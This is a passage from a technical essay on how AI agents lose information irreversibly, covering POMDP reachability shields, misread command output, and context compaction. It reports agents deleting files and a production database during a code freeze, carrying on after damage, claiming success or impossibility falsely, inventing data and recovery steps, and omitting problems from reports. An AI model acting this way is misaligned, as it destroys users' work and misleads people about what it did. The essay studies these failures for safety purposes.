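The strictest form of reversibility is cheaper to check because the planner can ignore everything outside the action's precondition.

### From which beliefs success is certain

An agent often doesn't need to restore an earlier state. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) check directly whether the agent can reach its goal. They call a belief winning if some policy reaches the goal from it with probability 1 and has no chance of entering a forbidden state on the way. A belief dead end is never winning.

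Whether a belief is winning depends only on which states it contains, not on how likely they are. If b(s) is the probability of state s and P^π(s) is the chance that policy π succeeds from s, the overall chance of success is

Σₛ b(s) P^π(s)

No P^π(s) can exceed 1, so the sum equals 1 only if P^π(s) = 1 for every state with a positive probability. Changing the odds between two settings from 50:50 to 99:1 doesn't change which states must meet this condition, but ruling out one of the settings does.

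In a finite model, the exact probabilities of the actions' effects don't matter either, only which effects are possible. Suppose the agent chooses at random among actions that keep it in winning beliefs. Its prospects then depend only on the true state and on the set of states it considers possible. There are finitely many such combinations, and the goal is within reach from each of them. There must therefore be a number of steps N and a probability p > 0 such that the agent succeeds within N steps with probability at least p, wherever it is. The probability that it has still not succeeded after m rounds of N steps is at most

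(1 − p)^m

which approaches zero as m grows.

The argument can fail in an infinite model, because p may keep shrinking. An agent whose successive attempts succeed with probabilities 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on always has some chance on the next attempt, but has a 69 per cent chance of never succeeding.

Because only the sets matter, a program can find the winning beliefs by starting with all of them and removing the losing ones:

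1. List every set of possible states that contains no forbidden state.
2. Count an action as safe in a belief if every belief it might lead to is still on the list.
3. Remove each belief that contains a state from which no sequence of safe actions has any chance of leading to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to remove.

The result, called a greatest fixpoint, is the largest set of beliefs that passes both tests. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) also uses fixpoints, first to avoid forbidden states and then to reach the goal.

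Step 3 has to hold for every state in the belief. If the agent could reach the goal from only one of two possible states, it might succeed, but it could not be sure of doing so.

### The server with two settings

Suppose the server has only two settings, and a wrong one destroys it. The agent's possible beliefs fall into six groups, and the procedure treats them as follows:

| What the agent knows | Result |
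|---|---|
| The server is running | Winning, since this is the goal |
| The server is idle, and the agent knows the right number | Winning |
| The server is idle, and the note is intact but unread | Winning |
| The server is idle, the note is blank, and the agent does not know the number | Removed in round 2 |
| The agent has applied a setting by guesswork, so the server is either running or destroyed | Removed in round 1 |
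| The server is destroyed | Removed in round 1 |

In round 1, the procedure removes the beliefs that contain a destroyed server, because no action can repair the server. These include the belief that follows a guess, even though the guess may have been right.

In round 2, an agent with a blank note can no longer safely apply either setting, because both lead to a belief that was just removed from the list. The agent can still read the blank note, overwrite it again or check the idle server, but none of these actions brings it closer to the goal. The procedure therefore removes the blank-note belief too.

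In round 3, guessing and overwriting the unread note have both become unsafe. Reading the note is still safe because it leads to a belief in which the agent knows the number and can start the server. The procedure removes nothing more and stops.

In the harmless version, no server is destroyed, so round 1 removes nothing and all the beliefs are winning. This remains true if the right setting sometimes fails to start the server, because the agent can keep trying.

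### Blocking actions that lead to a losing belief

Once the winning beliefs are known, they can serve as a shield, which is Junges and colleagues' term for a filter that blocks every action that might lead to a losing belief. In the two-setting server, the shield would stop the agent from guessing a setting, and from overwriting the note until the agent had read and remembered the number.

An agent that is blocked from taking bad actions may still never reach the goal, since it could keep reading the note forever. Junges and colleagues therefore assume that an agent that keeps returning to the same belief will keep trying every action permitted there. They prove that such an agent reaches the goal with probability 1.

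The main obstacle is the number of beliefs, or sets of states. The server with eight settings has 48 states, counting every combination of setting, note and server, so there are 2⁴⁸ beliefs, or about 280 trillion. Most of these can never occur, but larger models soon become unmanageable.

Junges and colleagues' program finds winning beliefs without listing all the sets. It looks for a simple policy that wins from some beliefs, treats those beliefs as shortcuts to the goal, and then looks for further beliefs from which a simple policy reaches a shortcut. This works for models with billions of sets. The program never counts a losing belief as winning, but it may miss some winning beliefs, and the shield then blocks safe actions.

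A policy based only on the current observation can fail even when a policy with memory would succeed. In one small maze, three squares look alike to the agent, but it has to go north in two of them and south in the third. Without memory, it must do the same in all three. An agent that remembers having already gone north can tell that it has reached the third square. In the worst case, the memory a winning policy needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

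### Certain success and probable success

Deciding whether a belief is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so any general method needs exponential time on some problems. Deciding whether some policy succeeds with a probability of at least, say, 99 per cent is harder, even though it asks less of the policy. Chatterjee and colleagues note in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) that this threshold question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every model. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that even approximate versions are undecidable.

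The removal procedure must end because it depends only on the set of possible states, and a finite model has finitely many such sets. The chance of success also depends on the exact probabilities in the belief, which can take infinitely many values. A policy may keep improving its chances by gathering more evidence, so a general method has no point at which it can stop searching.

Some cases are easy even though the general question is undecidable. In the earlier example with two remaining settings and a noisy sensor, a short calculation gives the chance of success. Limiting the number of actions also makes the question decidable, because a program can then check every policy.

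The check for winning beliefs would be a poor guide in the sensor example. It classifies the belief as losing no matter how reliable the repeated readings are, so the shield would block any action leading to it. A check that requires certainty can therefore stop an agent from taking a very small risk, while a check based on probabilities may never produce an answer.

### Where the checks disagree

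Suppose again that the agent can write on the note. The checks then give different verdicts on the same actions:

| Action | One fixed sequence restores every state the agent considers possible | Restorable by someone who knows the earlier state | The agent can still be sure of starting the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the unread note, fatal version | No | Yes | No |
| Overwrite the unread note, harmless version | No | Yes | Yes |
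| Overwrite the unread note when there is a second copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overwrite the note after reading it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start the server with the known right setting | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows the problem with using reversibility as a general rule for safe action. No action in the example returns a running server to its idle state, so an agent that took only reversible actions would never start it. The row with the second copy shows that requiring a fixed reverse plan can also be too strict, since the agent could read the copy and write the number back. Checking for winning beliefs gives the right verdict in all five rows, but someone must specify the goal in advance. The check would not have protected the note if the agent later needed it for another purpose.

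All these checks use a model of the actions, so their results hold in the real world only if the model is correct. Some mistakes in a model only cause false alarms. In the cloud experiment, one version of the model omitted the fact that a stopped machine has no network address, so the older tool reported that starting such a machine could not be undone. Daum and colleagues' program inferred the missing fact and corrected the result.

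A missing effect is more dangerous. Junges and colleagues' shield does not require the probability of each effect, but its model must include every possible effect. If the model lists a restart command as affecting only the server, when the command also clears the folder that contains the note, the procedure would classify the belief after the restart as winning. The shield would then let the agent restart the server before reading the note.

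## Why an agent may not know what it has lost

An agent that overwrites the unread note can work out how much harm it has done, because it computes its belief from its own actions and observations. In the fatal version of the server example, it knows that it is missing the right setting and can calculate that its best chance of starting the server has fallen to 1/8. It could have done this calculation before it touched the note.

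An agent can also recognise a belief dead end without knowing whether the evidence still exists. Suppose a cleaning command wipes the note half the time and produces no output. Afterwards, the agent can read the note and, if it is blank, guess one of the eight settings. Its best chance of success is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8, or 9/16. The belief is a dead end as soon as the command finishes, even if the note is intact.

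To make these calculations, the agent needs a correct model of its actions, an exact memory of what it has done and seen, and enough computing power. If it lacks any of these, it may calculate that success is certain when it is already in a belief dead end.

### Commands with unexpected effects

The restart command from the previous section also clears the folder containing the note, but the agent's model lists only the command's effect on the server. After the restart, the agent considers eight states possible. The note is intact in all eight, so none of them is the true state.

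If the agent tries to read the note, it sees a blank, which was impossible in all eight states. In the set version of the belief update, this observation eliminates every state. In the probability version, the observation has zero probability, so the formula divides by zero. Either way, the agent can infer that its model is wrong, but not which part, and the note is already gone. If it never tries to read the note, it has no reason to doubt the model.

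*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused their access to files or could be made to do so. In 27 of them, the agent was pursuing the right task but used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, treats that character as an abbreviation for the user's home directory unless it is specially marked, so the command deleted the home directory instead. In another report, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive. An agent that assumes its command did what it intended will wrongly believe it deleted the intended file, and won't know what it deleted instead.

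Even a correctly written command can have effects that aren't apparent from its text. For example, building a program may run scripts that came with other people's packages. In one of the reports, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

### The same output after success and failure

A correct model is not enough if the agent cannot tell whether a command has worked. Suppose an agent copies the note to another folder before overwriting the original. The copy command fails 2 per cent of the time. It prints nothing after 95 per cent of successes, but also prints nothing after 60 per cent of failures. If the agent sees blank output, the probability that the command failed is

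Pr(failure | blank) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.012 / 0.943 ≈ 0.013

Blank output is only weak evidence of success, because most failures produce it too. It lowers the chance of failure from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. If the command prints a message the agent cannot interpret, the chance rises to 14 per cent.

Whether a 1.3 per cent chance of failure is low enough depends on what the agent does next. If it overwrites the original note after a failed copy, the text is gone. Checking that the copy exists is worth the effort if losing the text would be more than about 79 times as bad as having to make the check. If the check gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that the copy failed falls to about 0.001 per cent when the agent finds the copy and rises to 93 per cent when it doesn't.

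Small risks also accumulate over a long session. If 50 such commands all produce blank output and their failures are independent, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one failed.

An agent that assigns failure a probability of zero cannot learn from evidence of failure. Each update multiplies the old probability by another number, so zero stays zero. If the copy is missing, the agent has to find another explanation, perhaps that it looked in the wrong folder. Even a tiny initial probability avoids this problem. If an agent starts by giving failure a one-in-a-million chance, an observation 1,000 times as likely after failure as after success raises that chance to about 0.1 per cent. A second independent observation of the same strength raises it to 50 per cent.

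Language-model agents do not normally do this arithmetic, but treating the absence of an error as proof of success has much the same effect. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports agents making this mistake. The study used three real software projects, each with an instruction file that agents load at the start of every session. One line in each file gave the old location of code or tests that the developers had since moved. Across 732 runs, agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to fix 22 bugs with that line left outdated, corrected or removed.

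In one project, the outdated line was a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. Agents that had this line used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The test program found no tests and exited with an error, but the agents had piped its output through "tail" or "head", which shorten text. By default, the shell reports only whether the last program in such a chain succeeded, so it reported success.

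In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one command ran no tests, and the coding tool flagged none of these commands as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its finished fix tested nothing. This never happened in the 40 Sonnet runs with the corrected line.

The pipe made the shell report success even though the tests had failed to run, but the agent could still see the failure if the output included the error message. In all 40 Sonnet runs, the output of the first such command said that the folder was missing and no tests had run. Haiku discarded error messages, and this evidence with them, in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old folder. There is no evidence in the study that either model meant to hide a failure.

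The agents lost nothing permanently, because they could run the tests again. In the two projects where agents used an outdated path, they found the current location in 130 of 133 such runs, usually within two more commands. They fixed the bug in nearly every run. The same mistake would have been more serious if an agent had deleted its only backup because the tests seemed to have passed.

The maintainers of these projects would usually not have learned about the problem. Agents mentioned the outdated path in only 21 of the 133 final reports and never corrected an instruction file, so the next session would have started with the same false information. It is unclear how often this happens elsewhere, because Mehtiyev and colleagues studied only two models from one company, three outdated lines, and mostly small bugs. They cite a survey in which Treude and Baltes found possibly outdated references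 in the instruction files of 23 per cent of 356 projects.

Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest using pipefail, a shell setting that makes a chain of programs count as failed if any program in it fails. They did not test it, and they note that it cannot help when an agent itself hides the error.

### Beliefs that omit the true state

Even if its model is correct and the output is informative, an agent may be unable to compute its belief exactly. A common shortcut is to represent the belief by a limited number of sample states. If the true state has probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is

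(1 − p)ⁿ

If the program draws 20 samples from the eight equally likely settings, it misses the right one 6.9 per cent of the time. It then estimates that setting's probability as zero, and no observation can raise the estimate unless the program adds new samples.

Sampling can also make an agent more confident without any evidence. Some programs redraw all their samples from the existing ones after each step. If an agent has overwritten the note and learns nothing further, the exact probability of each setting stays at 1/8, but the samples change by chance, and a setting that drops out cannot return. With 20 samples, the chance that two randomly chosen samples differ is multiplied by 19/20 at each step, on average. After 100 steps, all 20 samples agree on a single setting more than nine times out of ten, and that setting is wrong in seven out of eight of those cases. A planner that uses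 only the samples would then calculate that success is certain.

The complexity results in the previous section suggest that an exact calculation may take longer than the agent can wait. If the agent runs out of time, its conclusion depends on the method it was using. For the two-setting server, the removal procedure removes the belief with a blank note only in the second round, so an agent that stopped after the first round would consider it safe to overwrite the unread note.

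Stopping the faster program by Junges and colleagues early is less dangerous, because it never counts a losing belief as winning.

### Missing records and later questions

An agent that knows what it has lost may later lose that knowledge too. Suppose a program clears a folder that contains a note and a log of the program's own commands, then restarts with no memory of the session. It finds an idle server and an empty folder. It can't tell whether a note ever existed, so it has no particular reason to look for a copy or ask anyone what it contained.

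An agent may not know what it has lost even when it uses version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, a widely used version control system, stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. Deleting that folder can remove both the earlier versions and the record that they existed. A malicious program may erase records on purpose. In an example Zhong and colleagues use to explain their file system, YoloFS, a script gives an attacker access to a computer and deletes the system's audit log. A language-model agent can also lose instructions when software shortens its working record.

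An agent can compute everything correctly and still destroy evidence that matters only for a question nobody has asked yet. In the server example, overwriting last year's list of visitors destroys no information about the right setting. But if someone later discovers that a key went missing last year, the list would have helped identify who took it. The agent had no reason to consider this question when it overwrote the list.

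An agent can allow for unknown future questions only by guessing how likely they are. Even low probabilities matter when the agent deletes many files. If each of 100 deleted files has an independent 1 per cent chance of being needed later, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone will need at least one of them.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta lost files while testing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which relays a report by Mashable, describes him as a product lead at a cybersecurity firm, not a developer. Gupta published his own account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. Readers of the technology forum Hacker News quoted and debated it in a thread that the website frontpage reproduces.

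The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* (2025) dates the loss to 21 July. Together with the thread, WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) gives the following sequence:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files in it to another folder.
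2. The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
3. It ran a command to create the new folder beside the current one, and continued as if the command had worked.
4. It ran commands to move the contents of the old folder to the new one, and treated these as successful too.
5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes.
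6. The agent could not find the files either. It wrote that the command to create the folder had probably failed silently, that it had lost his data, and that the failure was irreversible.

According to Gupta, the new folder did not exist when the agent tried to move the files. In that case, he wrote, the Windows "move" command gives the file the name of the missing folder. The agent had asked to move all the files, so each one received the same name and overwrote the one before, leaving only the last. If he is right, the move was a many-to-one action that the agent thought was harmless.

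But this part of the account is a reconstruction, and Gupta said so himself. He wrote that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and had analysed the events with the help of AI. Several readers disputed the result:

- One wrote that "move" stops with an error when someone tries to move several files to a single file, so the files could not have overwritten each other in this way.
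- Another noted that overwriting should have left one file with the name of the missing folder, but the recorded output showed no such file.
- A third claimed that Windows creates a missing destination folder when moving several files. The files might then have arrived safely while the agent searched in the wrong place.
- A fourth speculated that Gemini CLI had deleted the files because their destination was outside the project folder.

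The missing file counts against Gupta's explanation. The third reader's explanation has a similar problem, because if it were right, the new folder should have appeared in the output. The fourth explanation fits the output better, although the reader offered no direct evidence for it. It is not even certain that the folder command failed, since the agent inferred this only after Gupta reported the folder missing.

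Whatever happened to the files, the agent started moving them without confirming that the destination existed. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta's analysis identified this missing check as the central failure. The check may not have been easy, because the destination was outside the project folder and the agent wrote that security restrictions prevented it from searching there. If so, the agent was moving files to a place it could not inspect, and it could have asked Gupta to look first.

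### What the 290 reports show

A single incident cannot show how often agents overlook the damage they cause. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 coding tools. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, which are public problem reports attached to software projects. Another 31 were posts on social media, 25 came from the forums of the products themselves and 18 from blogs, and the last 11 were entries in the National Vulnerability Database. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

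The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all the reports, including the first 100, so that the researchers could compare its labels with their own. They reviewed its other labels by hand and refined the definitions as they went.

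The results below come from the 207 incidents and exploits. Each percentage excludes reports that lacked the relevant information, and one total is 101 because of rounding.

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| How did the agent react? | It carried on as if nothing had gone wrong (68%), recognised the harm and apologised (21%), or made false claims about what had happened (11%) |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately (83%), later (10%), or not at all (8%) |
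| Could the user recover? | Easily (31%), with substantial effort (29%), only in part (17%), or not at all (23%) |

In 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome, at least some of the loss was permanent. Examples include personal files without a backup and code that the user had not yet committed to Git. As with the overwritten document discussed earlier, anyone who knew the exact contents could restore them.

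The 68 per cent figure describes what agents did, so it is only indirect evidence of what they had noticed. An agent can carry on even when its record contains an error message, as happened with the missing tests. An apology also doesn't show that the agent discovered the harm by itself. In Gupta's case, the agent apologised after he asked about the missing files.

These percentages describe public reports, not all mistakes that agents make. People are more likely to report a serious loss than one they reversed in a minute, so 40 per cent is probably too high for mistakes in general. The 68 per cent may also be too high, because users have little to report when an agent notices its mistake and repairs it at once. For example, suppose agents notice half of their mistakes, and users report 1 per cent of those but 10 per cent of the others. Agents would then have missed the mistake in 91 per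 cent of the reports.

Selection also works in the opposite direction, because nobody reports a loss that neither the agent nor the user notices. The 8 per cent of cases in which the affected user remained unaware came from security researchers and typically involved the theft of passwords or keys. The true share of unnoticed losses could therefore be higher or lower than the reports suggest, but the reports do show that agents have repeatedly carried on after destroying files.

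### Recoverable losses that seem final

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and declare something lost when it is still recoverable. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, reported that an AI agent from the programming service Replit had deleted his company's live production database. The AI Incident Database lists this as an unauthorised action during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent reportedly told Lemkin that it was impossible to roll the database back to an earlier version, but according to WinBuzzer, he eventually got his data back.

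Proving that a repair is impossible is harder than proving that it is possible, because an agent has to rule out every plan, including those its model leaves out, instead of finding one that works. If the model leaves out the service provider's backups, for example, the agent may calculate correctly and still conclude wrongly that the real database can't be repaired.

An unsuccessful search is only partial evidence that no copy exists. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a copy exists, and that a search would find an existing copy 60 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there is a copy is

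(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

Recovering discarded work can depend on knowing the tools. A contributor to the frontpage thread described how an agent used a Git command to discard the latest saved version of his project. He recovered it because he knew that Git keeps such versions for some time after they disappear from the normal history. Someone who did not know this might have assumed the work was lost.

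A false alarm does little harm if it only prompts the user to look for a backup, but it does more if the user gives up or the agent starts to replace what it assumes is gone. New files can overwrite any traces of the old ones left on a disk, and invented data can make the loss harder to notice. WinBuzzer reports that the Replit agent had created fake data, and Zhong and colleagues found a case in which an agent made up recovery steps.

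Asking the agent what happened may not settle the matter. Several contributors to the thread argued that a language model's explanation of its own mistake is only a plausible story. One replied that the explanation can still be useful, because the model can reread the record of the session much faster than a person can. The record may show which commands the agent ran and where it searched, but it cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. In Gupta's case, "I found no copy in the project folder" would have been true whatever had happened to the files.

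## Losing evidence from the agent's own working record

Working out what went wrong in a session depends on the record of it. A language-model agent also uses that record as its memory, and the software that runs the agent regularly replaces it with a shorter version. The agent can therefore lose evidence without running any destructive command.

### How the context serves as memory

A language model takes in a sequence of short pieces of text, called tokens, and produces more of them. Apart from what it learned in training, it knows only what is in that input, its context. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the loop that most popular coding agents share:

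1. The software starts a working record with standing instructions and a list of tools, and adds the user's message.
2. If the record is too long for the model, the software shortens it.
3. The software sends the record to the model, which replies with text and sometimes with requests to use tools.
4. The software adds the reply to the record, carries out the requests and adds their results.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model replies without requesting a tool.

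Step 2 is compaction. The software can select some items and drop the rest, or it can generate a new text. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for example, ask the model to summarise the session. The summary then replaces the record, and the next compaction starts from it. Codex warns users that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

Many agents also keep a full transcript on disk, but they don't work from it. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that if an agent wrote a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history each time the user asked something, each summary would cost $13 at mid-2026 prices for Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes.

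### Histories with the same summary

Suppose the agent in the server example reads the number on the note and then overwrites the note with a to-do list. The number is still in the agent's context. Later, compaction reduces the record to "Read the note and replaced its text with a to-do list. Next step: start the server." The summary omits the number, so the agent can no longer tell from its record whether it was 5 or 7.

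Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give the general argument. If H is a history and C(H) its summary, there can be two histories for which

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Compaction is a many-to-one action on the agent's memory because two different histories can produce the same summary. If a later question has a different answer in each history, the agent can't reliably answer it from the summary. The limit from the merging proof applies, so if the two histories are equally likely, the agent answers correctly at most half the time. Further reasoning from the summary can't improve on this, but a new observation can.

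Chai and colleagues argue that the problem arises because the software has to decide what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. If it knew the next question would be about the setting, it would need to keep only a single digit.

Two histories can also have the same summary and differ only in details that nobody will ever need. So the argument shows that a short summary can't keep enough information to answer every possible question, but it doesn't show that a particular summary has lost anything useful.

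### How much a summary must contain

Tirmazi and colleagues calculate how long a summary has to be for a given set of questions. Their model covers a single compaction:

1. A condenser turns the history into a message of at most B bits.
2. A question arrives, which the condenser did not know in advance.
3. An interpreter answers the question using only the message. The answer receives a score from 0 to 1, and the error is 1 minus the score.

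In a real agent, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it. The main theorem is that the smallest budget B that keeps the expected error at or below ε equals the one-way communication complexity of the same task. This is the number of bits that a person who knows the history must send, in one message, to a person who knows only the question, so that the second person can answer with an error of at most ε.

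The proof is short because the two problems are the same. The sender's rule for writing the message is a condenser, and the receiver's rule for using it is an interpreter. The theorem is useful because researchers have already worked out the communication complexity of many kinds of question.

Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that selection can need more space than generation. Suppose an agent has edited anywhere from none to all of eight files and must later list the edited ones without error. Each file's name takes 3 bits, so keeping all eight names takes 24 bits. A generated summary can instead mark each file as edited or not, which takes 8 bits.

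A selection can keep only the names of edited files, and the answer can depend only on which names it keeps. With eight files, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of edited files. Each set must lead to a different selection, because otherwise two sets would get the same answer. There are also only 256 possible selections, so the method must use all of them, including the one that contains all eight names. That selection is possible only when the agent has edited all eight files, and at 3 bits per name it needs 8 × 3 = 24 bits. For n files, where n is a power of two, generation needs n bits and selection needs n log₂ n.

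For some questions, even the best summary saves little space. Suppose an agent has recorded the 100 packages that a program depends on, out of about a million (2²⁰) that exist. The user may later ask whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could contain only one package, and it could be any package, so the summary must identify all 100 dependencies to guarantee a correct answer. This takes about 1,475 bits, compared with 2,000 for a plain list of the dependencies.

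Allowing some errors helps less than one might expect. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that never misses a recorded item but sometimes reports one that was never recorded. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it needs about 960 bits for the 100 packages. But if the user's list contains 100 packages that the program doesn't use, the filter has a 63 per cent chance of wrongly reporting at least one of them.

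These minimum lengths apply to any summariser, however capable. The theorem guarantees that a summary of the minimum length exists, but not that a language model can write or read one. It also doesn't cover questions chosen by someone who has seen the summary. Further compactions can only discard more information, but how quickly the error grows is an open problem.

An experiment by Tirmazi and colleagues suggests that actual summaries can fall far short of the best possible. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and compacted it with Anthropic's own service. According to the instructions, every later question would be whether a particular address was on the list. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, less than one bit per address, and described the list in general terms.

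In three runs of 200 questions each, the model was wrong on 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 per cent of them, no better than tossing a coin. A Bloom filter the same size as the summary would have been wrong on about a third. With the full list in its context, the model was wrong on only 2 per cent. Compaction therefore caused the errors, and the summary's small size explains only some of them. The experiment covered one service, one model and one kind of question.

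### When compaction destroys the last copy

How much it matters that a summary omits a fact depends on where else the fact survives:

| Where the number survives | Situation | How the agent can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| In the environment | The note is intact | Read the note again |
| Only in a stored transcript | The agent has overwritten the note, but the software saved the whole session | Open the transcript and find the number |
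| Nowhere | The agent has overwritten the note, and there is no transcript | It cannot, in the fatal version |

Compaction destroys information only in the last case. If the agent can read the transcript, the attainable information is still 3 bits, because searching the transcript is one of its harmless policies. But an agent that never thinks to search it does no better than one without a transcript. If the agent isn't allowed to open the transcript, the evidence is hidden.

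The last case can result from two steps that would each be harmless alone. Once the agent has read the note, the number exists both on the note and in the agent's context. Overwriting removes one copy and compaction may remove the other, so the full loss falls on whichever step comes second:

| Order after reading the note | Loss from the first step | Loss from the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite, then compact | 0 bits | 3 bits |
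| Compact, then overwrite | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Possibly no one can notice that the note has been overwritten and the record compacted. The model decides to overwrite the note, but the software usually compacts the record because it has reached a certain length, without checking whether the note still exists. The model may get no warning that compaction is about to happen.

The shield of Junges and colleagues has the same weakness if its model assumes perfect memory, because it then lets the agent overwrite the note once the agent knows the number. To protect the number, the model would have to include that compaction could happen after every step. The shield would then block the overwrite until the agent had started the server or the number was safe somewhere else.

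### What summaries leave out

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how compaction affects agents on long programming and research tasks. They ran four models in the same agent software (OpenCode) and varied when and how it compacted the record. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came after 160,000 tokens or after 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse with early compaction on PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

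Salle and colleagues think compaction does little harm on such benchmarks because the goal never changes and the agent's work is in files. If compaction removes the record of what the agent did, the agent can usually look at those files instead.

Rules that exist only in the context are more likely to be lost. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message forbids copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, 0.92 of these three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules on average, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

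The researchers also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and then checked whether the next summary contained them. It found 81 per cent of them. A second model, from another company, was stricter and judged 24.5 per cent missing instead of 19. The losses depended heavily on the kind of constraint:

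| Kind of constraint | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues argue that an agent can recover constraints on the product from its own files, but not constraints on its conduct. For example, if the agent has already written a warning message that the user asked for, it can find the message in the code, but it can't find the user's request to pause for review after each stage. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure how often agents recover either kind of constraint. The user may also remember the instruction, so the agent's context may not have held the only copy. However, an agent that has lost an instruction may have no reason to ask about it, and the user may not realise that it needs repeating.

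It is less clear whether these omissions change what agents do. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 missing constraints that became relevant again (29 per cent), compared with 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19 per cent). In ProgramBench, they broke a missing rule in 0.6 per cent of cases and a retained one in 0.3 per cent. Both differences could be due to chance. Compaction also can't explain most of the violations by Claude Opus 4.6, because 10 of the 12 runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction. Harmful cases may still be common enough to matter, since 28 of the 290 public reports collected by Zhong and colleagues involve instructions that had dropped out of an agent's context.

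In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) also found that repeated compaction removed constraints. They placed 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. The model retained 91 per cent of the decisions after one compaction, 62 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three. It used ordinary defaults in place of the missing decisions, without expressing doubt.

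A direct question about a missing fact can reveal a gap that the agent would not have noticed on its own. Zahn and Chana had a Claude model compress 2,000 invented facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, and then asked it 20 questions. It answered 40 per cent correctly and said it did not have the information for the rest.

The 40 per cent figure is hard to believe as a measure of how much information survives. If the 20 questions were representative, the summary held about 800 facts in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters per fact. The figure also conflicts with Zahn and Chana's own comparison of four models, none of which answered more than 5 per cent of questions correctly after a milder, 20-fold compression. Both tests used artificial lists, which are much harder to shorten than ordinary conversation.

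### What summaries add

Summaries can also mislead an agent by containing too much. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks in simulated everyday apps. Of the 44 failed runs, they excluded nine because the reference solution was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in a summary.

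Most of the entries were additions, so this does not show that compaction had dropped crucial facts. Of the 29 entries, 22 had no support in what the agent had observed, 3 contradicted it, and 4 were supported. Many compaction prompts encourage such additions. Min and Chen collected 29 prompts from widely used systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps, so the summariser has to plan as well as report.

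In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave out meditation. The agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no", and failed in two of three runs. The user's original instruction was still in the agent's context, so the agent had lost no information about the task.

Such a summary does lose the origin of each statement. Before compaction, the agent can see whether a sentence came from a tool or from a model's own reasoning. Afterwards, an observed fact and a guess can appear in the same form, so the agent can't tell from the summary which statements it should check.

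Min and Chen tried removing every entry for which a separate model found no source. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the agent's model. But 90.6 per cent of the entries without a source were correct, compared with 92.2 per cent of those with one, so the filter also removed many correct entries. The count of 29 should also be treated with some caution, because language models traced the failures and agents can follow unsupported entries and still succeed, as in the third run of the habit task.

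### Keeping the history outside the context

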